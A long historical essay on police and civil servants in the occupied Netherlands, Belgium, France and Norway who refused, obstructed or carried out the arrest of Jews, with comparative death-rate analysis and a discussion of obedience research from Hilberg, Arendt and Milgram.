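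On 9 March 1943 the marechaussee (military police) in the northern Dutch village of Grootegast received an order to take the last local Jews to Groningen station. Glatt (2016), in *Today in history*, counts eleven officers and seven Jews. The men first claimed that the Jews were ill, and had a doctor confirm it. When their superiors repeated the order, they refused. Yad Vashem's *Paying the Ultimate Price* describes how the commanders questioned each man separately, threatened him with a concentration camp and gave him time to change his mind. None did, and the Germans imprisoned them at Vught. The group's leader, Dirk Boonstra, later died in Dachau.

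One member of the group, Henk Drogt, went into hiding before the arrests. According to Yad Vashem's *Drogt, Henk*, he joined an armed resistance cell that attacked municipal registers and stole ration coupons and blank identity cards. The Germans caught him in August 1943 and executed him the following April. The prison's death register describes him as "policeman, refused to arrest Jews", but he was probably executed mainly for his months of armed resistance, since his colleagues were sent to a camp for the same refusal.

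In August 1943 several Oslo constables refused to arrest five young women who had failed to report for compulsory labour. The Norwegian police officer Gunnar Eilifsen backed them and was executed for it. The history blog Executed Today recounts that a first court let him off. Reich Commissioner Terboven kept him in custody and arranged a second hearing the same day, with judges he had picked and no defence. A firing squad shot Eilifsen the next morning. According to the Stockholm radio report in Papers Past's *Shot by Nazis*, the authorities then paraded the whole Oslo police force.

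Norway's military code allowed the death penalty for insubordination, but it did not cover policemen at the time of the execution. Quisling's government extended the code to them a few days later and made the change retroactive. The policemen who had arrested Jewish families nine months earlier therefore could not have cited a law that threatened them with death.

### Warnings

Police in Nancy, in occupied eastern France, were due to arrest the city's foreign Jews on 19 July 1942, three days after the Paris roundup began. Édouard Vigneron, who ran the foreigners' section at the central police station, warned them beforehand, together with his deputy, Pierre Marie, and five colleagues. The section kept the records on foreigners, so the men knew whom to warn. Yad Vashem France credits the seven with saving more than 350 people from arrest. By the usual account, police arrested 32 of the roughly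 385 people on the arrest list, or 8%, compared with about a third in Paris.

In Paris, Théophile Larue helped fewer people but did so repeatedly. On 15 July he warned eight Jewish families who lived in his building, according to Yad Vashem's *Larue Théophile & Madeleine (Cardot)*. He and his wife hid a woman and her daughter for a week, and he then walked them to the railway station in his uniform so that nobody would stop them. When the police arrested another woman he knew, he went to the prefecture, again in uniform, and said she was a Catholic and his daughter's godmother. The prefect was sceptical but released her. Larue survived the war and is not known to have been punished.

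Some of the policemen who gave warnings had taken part in earlier arrests. Men under Hubert Landes, the police chief of the small Protestant town of Vabre in southern France, joined a mass arrest of Jews in another town. According to The Algemeiner's *Police Chief From Small Town in France to Be Named Righteous* (2021), Landes decided that this must not happen again, and a year later he warned the people on the list before the next roundup. Many went into hiding or joined the Resistance. The town already sheltered Jews whom its people knew through the Paris garment trade, so those he warned had somewhere to go.

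Warning people could also achieve what open refusal did, with much less risk to the police. In September 1942 the marechaussee at Bedum, in the same province as Grootegast, had orders to arrest the only two Jews in the village, a married couple named Meijer. Two of the men warned the couple in time. The brigade's commander, who hated the NSB, regularly had people warned of arrests, and his men did not have to tell their superiors that they were disobeying.

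### Slow work and generous exemptions

René Bousquet began to take slow and careless work seriously because the results of the Paris roundup were disappointing. On 22 August 1942, four days before the roundup in the unoccupied zone, he told the prefects to report any official whose "indiscretions, passivity or ill will" had made their task harder. He would have had little reason to give this instruction if every policeman had been doing his best, though passivity is difficult to prove.

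At Vénissieux the obstruction took place after the arrests. Screening commissions, made up of officials and members of Jewish and Christian organisations, decided which prisoners qualified for an exemption. They kept 471 of the 1,016 prisoners off the train, including 108 children. According to the Comité français pour Yad Vashem, Lyon was the only regional prefecture in France from which no Jewish child left for deportation in 1942.

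Bousquet put Gilbert Lesage, who ran Vichy's social service for foreigners, in charge of selecting Jews for deportation. Lesage used the position to warn rescue organisations of raids. When Bousquet cancelled the exemptions, Lesage sent the selection officers his own instruction sheet, which exempted everyone under 16. The police reported him, but he stayed free until April 1944 and then spent the rest of the occupation in prison.

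The police intendant at Lyon, who supervised the regional police, also attended the screening and was willing to be lenient as long as he could believe he was applying the rules. A commission member remembered that he seemed to favour releases and mostly asked for documents to be checked. When he noticed that the charities' delegate was pleading for every prisoner, he said this could not go on. He said he had orders from Vichy, and that a man who took a government's pay had to carry out its orders or he was a "salopard" (a bastard).

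### False papers

An official could issue false papers on real forms with real stamps, which made them far safer than a forger's. Jean Philippe, who became a district police chief in Toulouse in late 1942, gave the Jewish underground identity papers with authentic police seals. Lucien Fayman, a member of the underground, later testified that young Jews had used the papers to reach Switzerland or hiding places in France.

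Philippe was also a leading member of Alliance, a resistance network, and used his post to prevent the arrest of other resisters. He could provide papers and warnings only while he remained a trusted policeman, so he had to do enough of his ordinary work to avoid suspicion.

### Resigning or staying to obstruct

In January 1943 Philippe received an order to list all the Jews in his district. He refused and resigned in a letter that condemned Vichy's collaboration. Yad Vashem's *I am unable to serve with loyalty* quotes a second letter, to the regional police chief, in which he called himself "too loyal to commit treachery". He went underground, but the Gestapo caught him on 28 January because a colleague was careless. The Germans executed him in March 1944.

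Philippe avoided making the list by resigning, but he gave up his access to the seals, and the next police chief could still compile the list. A willing successor could undo most of what an obstructive official had achieved. Vincent Azéma, the mayor of Banyuls near the Spanish border, issued papers to refugees until Vichy removed him, and *French Individuals Who Rescued or Aided Jews* describes his replacement as hostile. In Belgium, Jean Vossen was removed from the Interior Ministry and replaced by Gerard Romsée, who had Jews' identity cards stamped.

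These cases support Karel Frederiks's argument for staying at the Dutch Interior Ministry, which was that he expected an NSB man to replace him. But Ernst and Lesage used their posts to break orders, whereas Frederiks passed most orders on and then negotiated exceptions. An official can always say that his successor would be worse, so he could use the argument to stay indefinitely. Philippe had evidently decided at what point he would leave, and he did a good deal of damage to the authorities before then.

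By staying in their posts, the obstructors also took part in the operation. Lesage and the commissions at Vénissieux could save 471 people only by working within a procedure that sent 545 others to Drancy. If they had walked away, they would probably have saved nobody. That is a reasonable defence of people who tried to exempt everyone they could. It is much weaker for an official such as Papon, who claimed to have removed some names but also tried to fill the convoys.

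A quiet resignation by a junior official was probably the least effective form of refusal. N.H. de Graaf left the Dutch Ministry of Social Affairs in September 1940 over its ancestry checks. He avoided taking part himself, which had some value, but the ministry carried on without him. A senior official's resignation could have more effect, because subordinates would hear of it and the Germans would lose his experience. It would have had the most effect in the first months, when the Germans still wanted to look moderate and had few trained replacements.

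### What happened to those who refused

| Who | What they did | People helped | What happened to them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robert de Saint-Vincent, Lyon, August 1942 | Openly refused to provide troops | None directly | Lost his command; two years in hiding |
| Marechaussee, Grootegast, March 1943 | Openly refused to make arrests | Seven, at least that day | Imprisonment at Vught; Boonstra died in Dachau |
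| Gunnar Eilifsen, Oslo, August 1943 | Backed constables who refused to make arrests | Five, at least that day | Execution |
| Foreigners' section, Nancy, July 1942 | Warned Jews before a roundup | More than 350 | By some accounts, Vigneron later spent some months in prison |
| Théophile Larue, Paris, 1941–42 | Warned and hid Jews | Eight families and several others | No known penalty |
| Hubert Landes, Vabre, about 1943 | Warned Jews before a roundup | Number unknown | No known penalty |
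| Camille Ernst, Montpellier | Gave warnings and blocked internments | Hundreds of children, among others | Dachau; survived |
| Gilbert Lesage, unoccupied zone, 1942 | Gave warnings and issued his own exemptions | 108 children at Vénissieux, among others | Prison from April 1944 |
| Jean Philippe, Toulouse, 1942–43 | Supplied false papers, refused to list Jews and resigned | Number unknown | Execution, after resistance work |

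None of these men is known to have been sentenced to death simply for refusing to arrest Jews. Eilifsen's case concerned labour conscripts, and Drogt and Philippe had both worked for the Resistance. But Boonstra died because of where he was sent for refusing, so a Dutch policeman in 1943 had good reason to fear refusing openly.

In France the usual penalty was dismissal. A law of July 1940 let Vichy dismiss any official it found unsatisfactory, and some 2,200 people lost their posts in the first dismissals that September. The danger grew once the Germans took over, as the case of Jules Cros, the head of criminal investigation in Lyon, shows. In 1941 he let three detained resisters escape, according to Mémorial de Montluc's *Jules Cros*. His superiors moved him to a local police station, and Vichy soon dismissed him. The Gestapo arrested him in May 1943, and he died in Montluc prison in Lyon.

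Penalties varied just as much in other countries. The Brussels mayors kept their posts after refusing to distribute the star or lend their police. In Antwerp, a German officer threatened the police with a prison camp after some of them had warned Jews. The Danish police stayed out of the raid on the Jews in October 1943, and the Germans arrested them almost a year later for other reasons.

A constable could not know in advance which of these outcomes he would face, and many were surely afraid. But very few of the officials who later claimed that refusal meant death had actually faced that risk. Nobody threatened to execute Dutch clerks over the Aryan declaration in 1940, or the Paris prefecture's staff over sorting cards. Even policemen with good reason to fear refusing openly could often give a warning or search badly, and these methods usually saved more people than open refusal did.

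### Rescue awards and purge files

Most of these cases are known because Yad Vashem named the men Righteous Among the Nations, its title for non-Jews who risked their lives to save Jews. By September 2009 it had honoured 54 French policemen and gendarmes. Yad Vashem France says that nearly all of them were proposed by people they had saved. Refusals that failed to save anyone are therefore much less likely to be recorded, because the people who might have described them were dead. The same is true of a constable who knocked once and left, since the family inside probably never learned his name. *Camille Mathieu* (Giraud, 2020) mentions a memorial to the unknown Righteous, whom Yad Vashem could not honour for lack of testimony.

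The awards probably also make refusal look more dangerous than it was, because the title requires a risk to one's life. An official who refused safely may not qualify, however many people he helped. The share of French policemen who received the title, 54 out of roughly 100,000, is certainly not the real rate of refusal.

Purge files tend to exaggerate obstruction instead, and a prefect's private intentions are harder to check than the policemen's stories that Joly compared with concierges' testimony. *Qu'est-ce qu'un préfet déporté ?* (Barbier, 2016) examines the French prefects whom the Germans deported. Purge committees tended to favour these men just because they had been in a camp, and people later assumed that a deported prefect must have resisted and rescued Jews. Barbier finds that about three-fifths had successful careers under Vichy and varying links to the Resistance, and that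 the Germans had taken them as prominent hostages. Ernst's time in Dachau therefore does not prove that he protected Jews, and the case for him depends on what he did in Montpellier.

Which refusals people remember also depends heavily on chance. Yad Vashem honoured the other Grootegast policemen in 1988 but left out Drogt, because he had escaped before the arrest and was not on the list it received. It recognised him twenty years later, after his son told the story to an Israeli airline pilot on a flight to South Africa.

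## Why the death rate was higher in the Netherlands than in Belgium or France

About 75% of the Jews in the Netherlands died in the persecution, compared with about 40% in Belgium and 25% in France. Historians call this the Dutch paradox, because the Netherlands had a reputation for tolerance and less antisemitism than France. In 1979 the sociologist Helen Fein tried to explain such differences by antisemitism, the integration of Jews, public protest and how much warning Jews had before the deportations. De Haan (2010), in *Imperialism, Colonialism and Genocide*, points out that all four factors should have favoured Jewish survival in the Netherlands.

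Presser suggested in 1965 that the death rate was higher in the Netherlands because the Dutch authorities cooperated with the occupiers. If he was right, the death rate should be highest where local officials and police cooperated most. Griffioen and Zeller's arrest figures allow a partial test of this.

### The police share of the difference

In their EHRI chapter, the two historians first compare the Netherlands with Belgium. Dutch regular police, alone or as the main force, arrested about 26,000 Jews. Belgian police helped to seize about 4,300, mostly in Antwerp. As shares of the whole Jewish population, this gives:

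Netherlands: 26,000 ÷ 140,000 = 19%

Belgium: 4,300 ÷ 66,000 = 7%

The difference is 12 percentage points. The death rates differ by about 35 points, so the larger role of the Dutch police would explain about a third of the gap.

This calculation assumes that everyone the regular police arrested would otherwise have escaped, which is unlikely because the Germans had other ways of making arrests. The Henneicke column, a group of 54 Dutch Nazis who hunted Jews for money, caught about 8,370 people in Amsterdam (Croes 2006, *The Holocaust in the Netherlands and the Rate of Jewish Survival*). That is nearly a third as many as the entire regular police arrested.

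The alternative assumption is that, without the police arrests, the people arrested would have run the same risk of deportation as other Jews in their country. The Germans deported about 71% of the Jews in the Netherlands whom the regular police had not arrested, and about 34% of those in Belgium. The police would then have added about 5 points to the Dutch rate and 4 to the Belgian one, which explains almost none of the difference. This estimate is probably too low, because without the arrests the other forces would have had 26,000 more people to find. One-third is therefore best read as an upper limit on the share of the difference that the arrests themselves explain. It excludes other officials' contributions, such as the registers and the labour camps.

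### The French puzzle

French police and French-run camps accounted for at least 61% of the roughly 80,000 victims in France, or about 49,000 people, which was 15% of the Jews in the country.

| | Netherlands | Belgium | France |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jews seized by regular local police | 26,000 | 4,300 | 49,000, including deaths in French camps |
| Share of the Jewish population | 19% | 7% | 15% |
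| Death rate | 74% | 38% | 25% |
| Death rate minus the police share | 55% | 31% | 10% |

French police seized twice as large a share of the Jewish population as Belgian police did, yet the French death rate was much lower, so police participation alone does not predict the death rate. The last row is rough because some deportees survived, but it shows that most of the difference between the countries remains after subtracting the police share. In the Netherlands, the Germans and their other helpers seized far more Jews without the regular police than they did in France.

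Griffioen and Zeller explain France's lower death rate by the Vichy government's power over its own police. Vichy had volunteered to take part in the mass arrests, but it could also suspend them, and did so in September 1942. The Dutch secretaries-general had no such power by then.

Vichy's agreement with the Germans also protected Jews with French citizenship for a time. About 24,500 of the dead were citizens, and the rest were immigrants and refugees. The two groups were similar in size before the war, so roughly 15% of the citizens and 35% of the others died. In the Netherlands, the Germans deported Jews with Dutch citizenship from the start. But even the foreign Jews in France died at less than half the Dutch rate, so the protection of citizens cannot fully explain the difference.

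### German control and deception

The German police had more freedom to act in the Netherlands than anywhere else in western Europe. The historian Hans Blom, whose 1987 comparison started much of the later research, stressed that four of the five leading men in the German civil administration were Austrian Nazis with strong antisemitic convictions. In Belgium, most German policemen belonged to the military police and answered to the army. Reeder agreed with Himmler in July 1942 to exempt the roughly 4,000 Jews with Belgian citizenship from deportation, an exemption that lasted until September 1943.

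German control also shaped the methods of deportation. In February 1941 German police seized about 400 young Jewish men in the streets of Amsterdam, in front of many witnesses. The underground Communist Party called a strike, which spread through the city and nearby towns on 25 and 26 February before German forces crushed it. From 1942 the Germans relied more on deception. Griffioen and Zeller argue that the strike had taught them to avoid open violence against Dutch Jews.

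One German method was to let Jews believe they were safe where they were. The Germans left Jewish hospitals, orphanages and old people's homes alone for months and began emptying them in January 1943. They presented a new transit camp at Vught as a labour camp. More than 20,000 deportees, about a fifth of the Dutch total, came from these institutions, Vught and the labour camps that Rauter had cleared in October 1942. In Belgium the military administration postponed deportations from the same kinds of institution in early 1943.

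The labour camps also made it harder for families to hide. In July 1942 the Germans took many younger heads of households in Groningen for labour. The researchers cited by NL Times conclude that this effectively made hostages of their families, few of whom went into hiding.

From September 1942 the Germans issued temporary exemptions from deportation, which covered as many as 46,000 people that December. They then withdrew most of the exemptions in stages and arrested the holders at their registered addresses during the evening curfew. Griffioen and Zeller think the exemptions led many people to try to delay deportation legally instead of going into hiding.

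Croes objects that exemptions could have mattered only in Amsterdam, where 28,800 people held them in November 1942, compared with 12,800 in the rest of the country. But some 60,000 Jews had lived outside Amsterdam in 1941, so at least one in five of them had an exemption. His stronger objection is that about half of those called up in Amsterdam from September onwards refused to report.

The Jewish Council of Amsterdam helped to distribute the exemptions. It had no formal status and took orders directly from German officials and police in the city, whereas its counterparts in Belgium and France had a legal basis and some room to negotiate. The French one formally answered to a French agency. The historian Dan Michman, whose work de Haan summarises, compares the Amsterdam council to those the Germans imposed in Poland. The Amsterdam council's staff and their families had a strong reason to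 cooperate because their exemptions depended on it. The council probably made the German deception more effective, but it is hard to separate its influence from that of the police who controlled it.

Between March and July 1943 the Germans sent 34,000 Jews from the Netherlands to the Sobibor extermination camp, and 18 survived. Blom argued that these deportations could account for the difference with Belgium, because deportations from the rest of western Europe were interrupted during those months. They can explain only part of the difference, since without the Sobibor deportees the Dutch death rate would have been about 50%, still 12 percentage points above Belgium's. The interruption was also incomplete, as the twentieth transport left Mechelen, in Belgium, that April.

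### Hiding places

In Belgium the violent raids of August and September 1942 quickly persuaded the remaining Jews to go into hiding. They stopped wearing the star, sold their furniture and looked for false papers. Many were immigrants from eastern Europe who had experienced persecution before. By September, Jewish communists and Zionists had set up a joint underground network. In December Reeder reported to Berlin that the Jews still in the country were hiding and that further transports would be very difficult.

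Non-Jewish Belgians and French people began to need hiding places in October 1942, when the Germans introduced or extended compulsory labour in Germany. Networks formed to hide them, and Jews could use some of these. Similar networks developed in the Netherlands only after the large strikes of April and May 1943, by which time most of the Jews who would be deported had already been taken.

Blom also thought the crowded, largely unforested Dutch landscape made it harder to hide. Griffioen and Zeller reply that 200,000 to 300,000 Dutch men later hid from forced labour in the same landscape. People could therefore hide there with enough help, although better terrain might still have saved some Jews who found none.

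Croes puts more weight on the hunt for Jews in hiding. He estimates that at least 28,000 Jews hid in the Netherlands and that the police and their helpers caught about 12,000 of them, or 43%. For Belgium, his figures are 30,000 in hiding and at most 8,240 caught, or 27%. Griffioen and Zeller think the Dutch share was closer to a third, because the registers of "punishment cases" at Westerbork also included people arrested for breaking the curfew or not wearing the star. But the registers were also incomplete. In Rotterdam, the police arrested at least 897 Jews in hiding, while Westerbork recorded only 285 punishment cases from the city.

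Even on Croes's figures, the hunt for Jews in hiding explains little of the difference between the Dutch and Belgian death rates. If the Germans had caught only 27% of those hiding in the Netherlands, about 4,300 more people would have survived, and the death rate would have been 3 percentage points lower. The share of Jews who hid made a larger difference. About 45% went into hiding in Belgium, compared with 20% in the Netherlands. If 45% had hidden in the Netherlands too, and the police had still caught 43% of them, the death rate would have been about 14 points lower.

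### Differences between Dutch municipalities

Croes and the sociologist Peter Tammes approached the paradox by comparing places within the Netherlands. For their 2004 dissertation, they found lists of Jewish inhabitants that municipalities had compiled for the Germans in 1941 and 1942. The lists covered 126,619 people in 306 of the 496 municipalities where Jews lived. Croes and Tammes matched the names and dates of birth against a memorial book of the dead, and counted anyone they could not match as a survivor. This gave a survival rate of 29.6%, slightly above the accepted national figure of 27.1%, because spelling mistakes left some of the dead unmatched.

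Survival rates ranged from 20% in the province of Drenthe to 51% in Utrecht and 56% in Zeeland, where few Jews lived. In Amsterdam the rate was 25%. Tammes (2017), in *Surviving the holocaust*, later checked the Amsterdam list against records of victims and survivors and found that between 74.3% and 75.3% had died.

Even outside Amsterdam, about 64% of the Jews in Croes and Tammes's lists died, a far higher share than in Belgium as a whole. Amsterdam therefore doesn't fully explain the difference between the two countries, although De Haan writes that it largely determined the low average survival rate in the Netherlands.

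To explain the variation, Croes and Tammes used a statistical model of the 47 municipalities with at least 100 Jewish inhabitants. It separated the effects of individuals, municipalities and German police districts. Survival was lower where more of the local policemen had been pro-German, measured by dismissals after the war, and higher where more Catholics or more Jewish converts to Christianity lived. The police result suggests that the conduct of local forces mattered, though 47 municipalities are few for testing so many influences at once.

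Until 1944, the German security police in Utrecht left the search for hidden Jews mainly to a special branch of the city's detectives. These detectives worked under loose supervision and let many Jews go, sometimes for money.

Having a pro-German mayor made no significant difference to Jewish survival in the full model. De Haan cites the same dissertation for the opposite finding, that survival fell sharply under Nazi mayors, perhaps because he relied on a simpler comparison earlier in the dissertation. If the full model is right, it weakens the argument that mayors should have stayed in office to keep the NSB out, because Jews were apparently no safer in the towns where mayors did keep it out.

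### Religious minorities

In *Protectors of Pluralism*, the political scientist Braun looks at who was willing and able to hide Jews. He starts with Almelo and Borne, neighbouring textile towns in the eastern Netherlands. In Almelo, where Catholics were a minority, two chaplains sheltered Jews in a church and then placed them with trusted parishioners. No such network emerged in Borne, where Catholics were the majority. Braun gives survival rates of 42% for Almelo and 22% for Borne. Croes's list has 43% and 34%, which makes the contrast much weaker.

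Braun (2016) argues in *Religious Minorities and Resistance to Genocide* that local religious minorities were better able to work in secret, because their members were committed and knew one another well, and that their leaders felt more empathy with another threatened minority. For his main evidence, he mapped the homes of 93% of Dutch Jews and the churches around them. Jews who lived near minority churches were more likely to evade deportation. This was true of Catholic churches in Protestant regions and Protestant churches in Catholic ones, so neither faith's doctrine explains the pattern.

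He also compared Jews within the same municipality to rule out the possibility that some towns were simply more tolerant. The book extends the study to 52,000 Jews in Belgium and finds the same pattern.

Tammes (2020), in a review of *Protectors of Pluralism*, doubts that the method suits cities such as Amsterdam, where no denomination had a clear majority. He also points out that Jews who lived near a minority church may still have received help from someone in the majority, and that Braun did not account for the share of policemen who collaborated. The comparisons within municipalities partly address this last objection, because people in the same town usually faced the same police force.

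Braun's work explains local differences better than national ones. The Netherlands had many religious minorities but also the highest death rate of the three countries, while Belgium was overwhelmingly Catholic.

### Dutch obedience

Blom and the British historian Bob Moore both cited Dutch deference to authority as one reason so few Jews survived. Croes and Tammes tested this by comparing the share of Christians in each municipality with the vote for the parties their churches told them to support. Where Christians followed this advice more closely, more Jews survived, the opposite of what the theory predicts.

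The test is clever but indirect, because someone who voted as his church minister advised in 1939 did not necessarily obey a German decree in 1942. The Dutch churches protested against the persecution, so obedient churchgoers may have had an extra reason to help Jews. A comparison of Dutch towns also cannot rule out a cause that affected them all. Croes dismisses the nearly complete registration of Jews as an explanation because it did not vary between municipalities, but it could still have raised the risk everywhere.

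Comparing the three countries provides a stronger argument against Dutch obedience as the main cause. Belgian municipalities also kept registers of Jews, and French police arrested a larger share of their country's victims than Dutch police did. Jews in Belgium and the Netherlands ignored the first call-up orders at about the same rate. The first anti-Jewish measures led to public protests only in the Netherlands, and the February strike had no equivalent in Belgium or France.

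The obedience of civil servants and police made the deportations easier in all three countries, so it cannot by itself explain why the death rates differed. Its effect depended on who had the power to stop the arrests. The Vichy government had that power in France, but in the Netherlands it belonged to Rauter, who could replace regular policemen when they became reluctant.

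## Careerism, legalism and role obedience as explanations

Historians usually explain the compliance of Dutch, Belgian and French officials as a mixture of careerism, legalism and role obedience. Careerism means complying to keep or improve one's post, pay or standing. Legalism means treating an order as acceptable because it came in the correct legal form and through the proper channel. Role obedience means doing what one's position requires and leaving responsibility for the result to superiors.

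These motives often occur together, since an official who obeys his superior usually also protects his job. But they predict different conduct. A careerist would comply most readily when promotion or dismissal is at stake, and become less reliable once the regime looks likely to lose. A legalist would resist an irregular order but carry out a harmful one that has the right form. An official who obeys because of his role would complete his own step, leave responsibility to his superior and stop when told to.

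### Careerism

Vichy gave its senior officials good reason to worry about their careers. In a review of a book on the wartime prefects, Rosenberg (2024) reports that the new government appointed 82 of the 87 prefects within a year of taking power, and that on average more than half left their posts each year. Those who stayed received higher pay. One contributor to the book finds no prefect or subprefect actively working for a clandestine organisation before 1943, only more junior officials. Careerism may explain this, because senior men had the most to lose, but Vichy and the Germans also chose and watched them more carefully.

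In *Faire des choix*, the historian Marc Olivier Baruch suggests that every new dictatorship offers its officials a bargain, excluding the "unworthy" and rewarding the "worthy" in return for obedience. Officials who remained could also hope to get the posts of dismissed colleagues.

Maurice Papon is the clearest careerist in these cases. He did more than his orders required, and by 1943 he was helping the Resistance while still sending people to Drancy. But Camille Ernst held the same post in Montpellier, under the same government, and used it to sabotage arrests. Their career incentives were similar, so they cannot explain why the two men behaved so differently. Careerism also explains little about the 200,000 Dutch public employees who received the Aryan declaration in 1940. Most could expect no promotion for signing, though many surely worried about their jobs.

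### Legalism

Officials under occupation often cared a great deal about legal form. Before the Dutch secretaries-general had settled whether to cooperate at all, they discussed whether the Germans should exclude Jews by decree. Danish police had already held communists for two months when parliament passed a law permitting the detentions.

Baruch gives a French example. Vichy's administrative courts applied criteria they had developed under the Republic and refused to review the regime's laws. But Vichy had no working parliament. In 1941 a law professor in Paris taught his students that these "laws" were really decrees discussed by the ministers and signed by Pétain, though Baruch knows of no other professor who taught this. A strict legalist could have used this argument to review the anti-Jewish statutes.

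Legalism cannot explain why officials complied with orders that lacked proper legal form. The Antwerp police detained people after a telephone call, and took infants from their homes although Belgian law allowed no such arrest. The Dutch secretaries-general noticed that the first exclusion order conflicted with their Constitution, but still found a way to apply it. Legal form seems to have reassured senior officials more often than it determined their actions. It may have mattered more to a junior clerk, who had a circular from his own ministry and no easy way to check whether it was lawful.

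### Role obedience

Karel Frederiks advised Dutch officials to cover themselves by referring to a superior, a clear example of role obedience. Bakker argues that the administrative system formally covered everyone's responsibility in this way, and that its members put its survival first.

Marcel Peyrouton, the French interior minister who signed the first anti-Jewish statute, likewise told his judges after the war that he was a civil servant, neither a republican nor an anti-republican. He added that if he had had to ask himself which he was, he would have done so 35 times in a 35-year career.

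Some police units behaved almost exactly as role obedience predicts. The Hungarian gendarmes of the Galánta battalion left Budapest on Horthy's orders, then followed the Interior Ministry's orders to deport Jews from the surrounding towns. Jozef De Potter's police in Antwerp stopped helping with German arrests after the prosecutor told him such arrests were crimes.

But submission to authority alone doesn't explain why other officials did more than they had to. The Paris prefecture selected thousands more names than René Bousquet had promised the Germans, and some Belgian municipalities made separate cards for young children. Jacob Lentz designed a Dutch identity card that was far harder to forge than the Germans could have expected.

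Loyalty to their own service could explain both officials' obedience and their extra effort. Van Goethem finds that officials in Antwerp behaved much like those in other Belgian cities between 1940 and 1942, and sees similarities with the raids in Paris and Amsterdam. In his view, administrations are especially concerned with keeping their institutions running after a change of power. Bousquet's determination to keep control of the French police is an extreme example. On this reading, many officials cared about doing the work well and keeping control of it, and paid too little attention to its purpose.

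### Hilberg on divided work and Arendt on Eichmann

Raul Hilberg's *The Destruction of the European Jews* (1961) is the classic account of how an administration can destroy a people when most of its officials never touch a victim. Drawing largely on captured German documents, Hilberg describes a process that began with defining who was Jewish and moved on to seizing Jews' property, concentrating them and killing them. No single agency ran this process; ministries, railways and police forces each contributed work close to their normal duties, and officials often solved problems before anyone told them to.

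Hilberg also examined how these officials justified themselves. Many believed that wrongdoing began just after their own task, with the next man in the process. He was writing mainly about Germans, but officials in the occupied countries reasoned in similar ways. A registrar could point out that he had arrested nobody. The Antwerp police distinguished arresting people from fetching and holding them for the Germans.

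The division of labour helps explain why Dutch clerks compiled the register with so little trouble, while Dutch policemen became reluctant within weeks of starting the evening arrests. It does not explain why thousands of Paris policemen took families from their homes in July 1942.

The philosopher Hannah Arendt proposed a different explanation after attending Adolf Eichmann's trial in Jerusalem in 1961. She saw an ordinary, ambitious man who did not think about what he was doing, and called this the "banality of evil". Later research has largely discredited her portrait of Eichmann himself. The American Scholar's *New Insight on a Famous Study* describes Bettina Stangneth's evidence from Eichmann's postwar exile in Argentina, where he was proud of his "creative" work and regarded extermination as a duty. He had also defied Himmler when he thought Himmler was straying from the policy.

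Arendt's description of Eichmann as thoughtless fits some local officials better than it fits him. In September 1940 a section head at the Dutch Interior Ministry looked up the definition of a Jew in the Nuremberg Laws and recommended it to the Germans as if he were filling a gap in a regulation. But the Dutch Finance Ministry official who signed the Aryan declaration had thought about it enough to predict that people would one day be ashamed.

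### Milgram's experiments

In 1961, the psychologist Stanley Milgram began trying to measure obedience in a laboratory at Yale University. Volunteers thought they were in a study of memory. Each had to give a "learner" in another room an electric shock for every wrong answer, using 30 switches labelled from 15 to 450 volts. The learner was an actor and the shocks were fake. If a volunteer hesitated, the experimenter told him to go on.

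Milgram (1963) started from the observation that people ordinarily obey a legitimate authority's commands. In the best-known version of his experiment, all 40 men gave what they thought were shocks of at least 300 volts, and 26 (65%) went to 450. Milgram later argued that people in this position enter an "agentic state", seeing themselves as instruments of another person's will and no longer feeling fully responsible. This is close to a psychological theory of role obedience.

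The 65% is only one of many results. Haslam, Loughnan and Perry (2014), in *Meta-Milgram*, combined data from 21 versions of the experiment, with 740 participants in total, and found that 43.6% went to the end. Obedience varied with, among other things, how legitimate and consistent the experimenter seemed, how close the learner was and whether others urged the participant to stop. According to *Manufacturing Pessimism*, Milgram also tested the method in advance to produce high compliance, so no version gives a natural rate of human obedience.

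Some variations of Milgram's experiment resemble office work under occupation. In one, 40 men read out the memory test while someone else gave the shocks, and 93% carried on, according to a psychology textbook published by Macmillan. This supports Hilberg's point about divided work.

Participants in Milgram's experiments also obeyed less when they could stop without an argument. *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner* (Grzyb and Dolinski, 2025) cites a comparison of his conditions. On average, 55% of participants went to the end when stopping required a direct clash with the experimenter, but only 11% did when it did not. A policeman who warned a family, or knocked once and reported that nobody was home, also avoided a confrontation with his superior. This may be one reason why quiet obstruction was more common than open refusal.

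Some of Milgram's participants doubted that the shocks were real. In *Credibility and Incredulity in Milgram's Obedience Experiments*, Perry, Brannigan and colleagues (2019) found that in 18 of 23 versions of the experiment, people who fully believed they were causing pain gave weaker shocks on average than those who had doubts. Similarly, officials who believed in July 1942 that deportees were going to labour camps may have found it easier to comply.

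Milgram's obedience experiments are a poor guide to what people do when they have time to reflect. A volunteer had to decide within minutes, alone with the experimenter. Norwegian policemen had a month between arresting the Jewish men and arresting the women and children, and could talk to their families and colleagues in between. The learner was also a stranger who had apparently been given that role by chance, whereas the authorities had been separating Jews from everyone else for years.

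### Identification with the authority's purpose

The psychologists Alexander Haslam and Stephen Reicher reject the idea that people obey blindly. Haslam and Reicher (2012), in *Contesting the “Nature” Of Conformity*, argue that people cause harm when they identify with an authority and believe in its purpose. They call this engaged followership. (Alexander Haslam did not write *Meta-Milgram*, whose first author is Nick Haslam.)

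Haslam and Reicher draw part of their evidence from the experimenter's prompts in Milgram's obedience studies. Participants tended to continue when he said the experiment required it, which appealed to the value of science, but typically refused when he said they had no choice. Haslam and Reicher also ran their own prison experiment, in which they randomly assigned men to be guards or prisoners. The men acted out these roles only once they identified with their group.

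The evidence that Milgram's participants identified with the experimenter is indirect, because Milgram never measured identification. Haslam and Reicher later asked observers to read descriptions of the different versions of the experiment and estimate how strongly each would make people identify with the experimenter. The estimates matched the obedience rates well, but *Shock Treatment*, a later paper defending the theory, concedes that after-the-fact estimates limit what one can conclude.

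Grzyb and Dolinski offer another explanation for the failed prompt. The experimenter had promised participants that they could leave, so telling them they had no choice broke his word. In their own experiment, with 80 people and a shortened series of shocks, 22.5% of participants who had first taught the learner the material refused, compared with 10% of those who only tested him. The difference could be due to chance, but those who had taught him also needed significantly more prompting. Feeling some responsibility for a person may make it harder to hurt them.

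Le and Caspar, in *The Effect of Experimenter Identification on (Dis)Obedience and Its Mechanisms*, used real shocks to test engaged followership, the idea that people obey authorities they identify with. An experimenter in Ghent told each of 70 participants 64 times to give another participant a mildly painful shock. At least 49 refused more than five times, and those who identified strongly with the experimenter refused about as often as the rest. The participants knew they would swap places halfway through, which may have made them more reluctant to cause harm than a policeman who would never be among the people he arrested.

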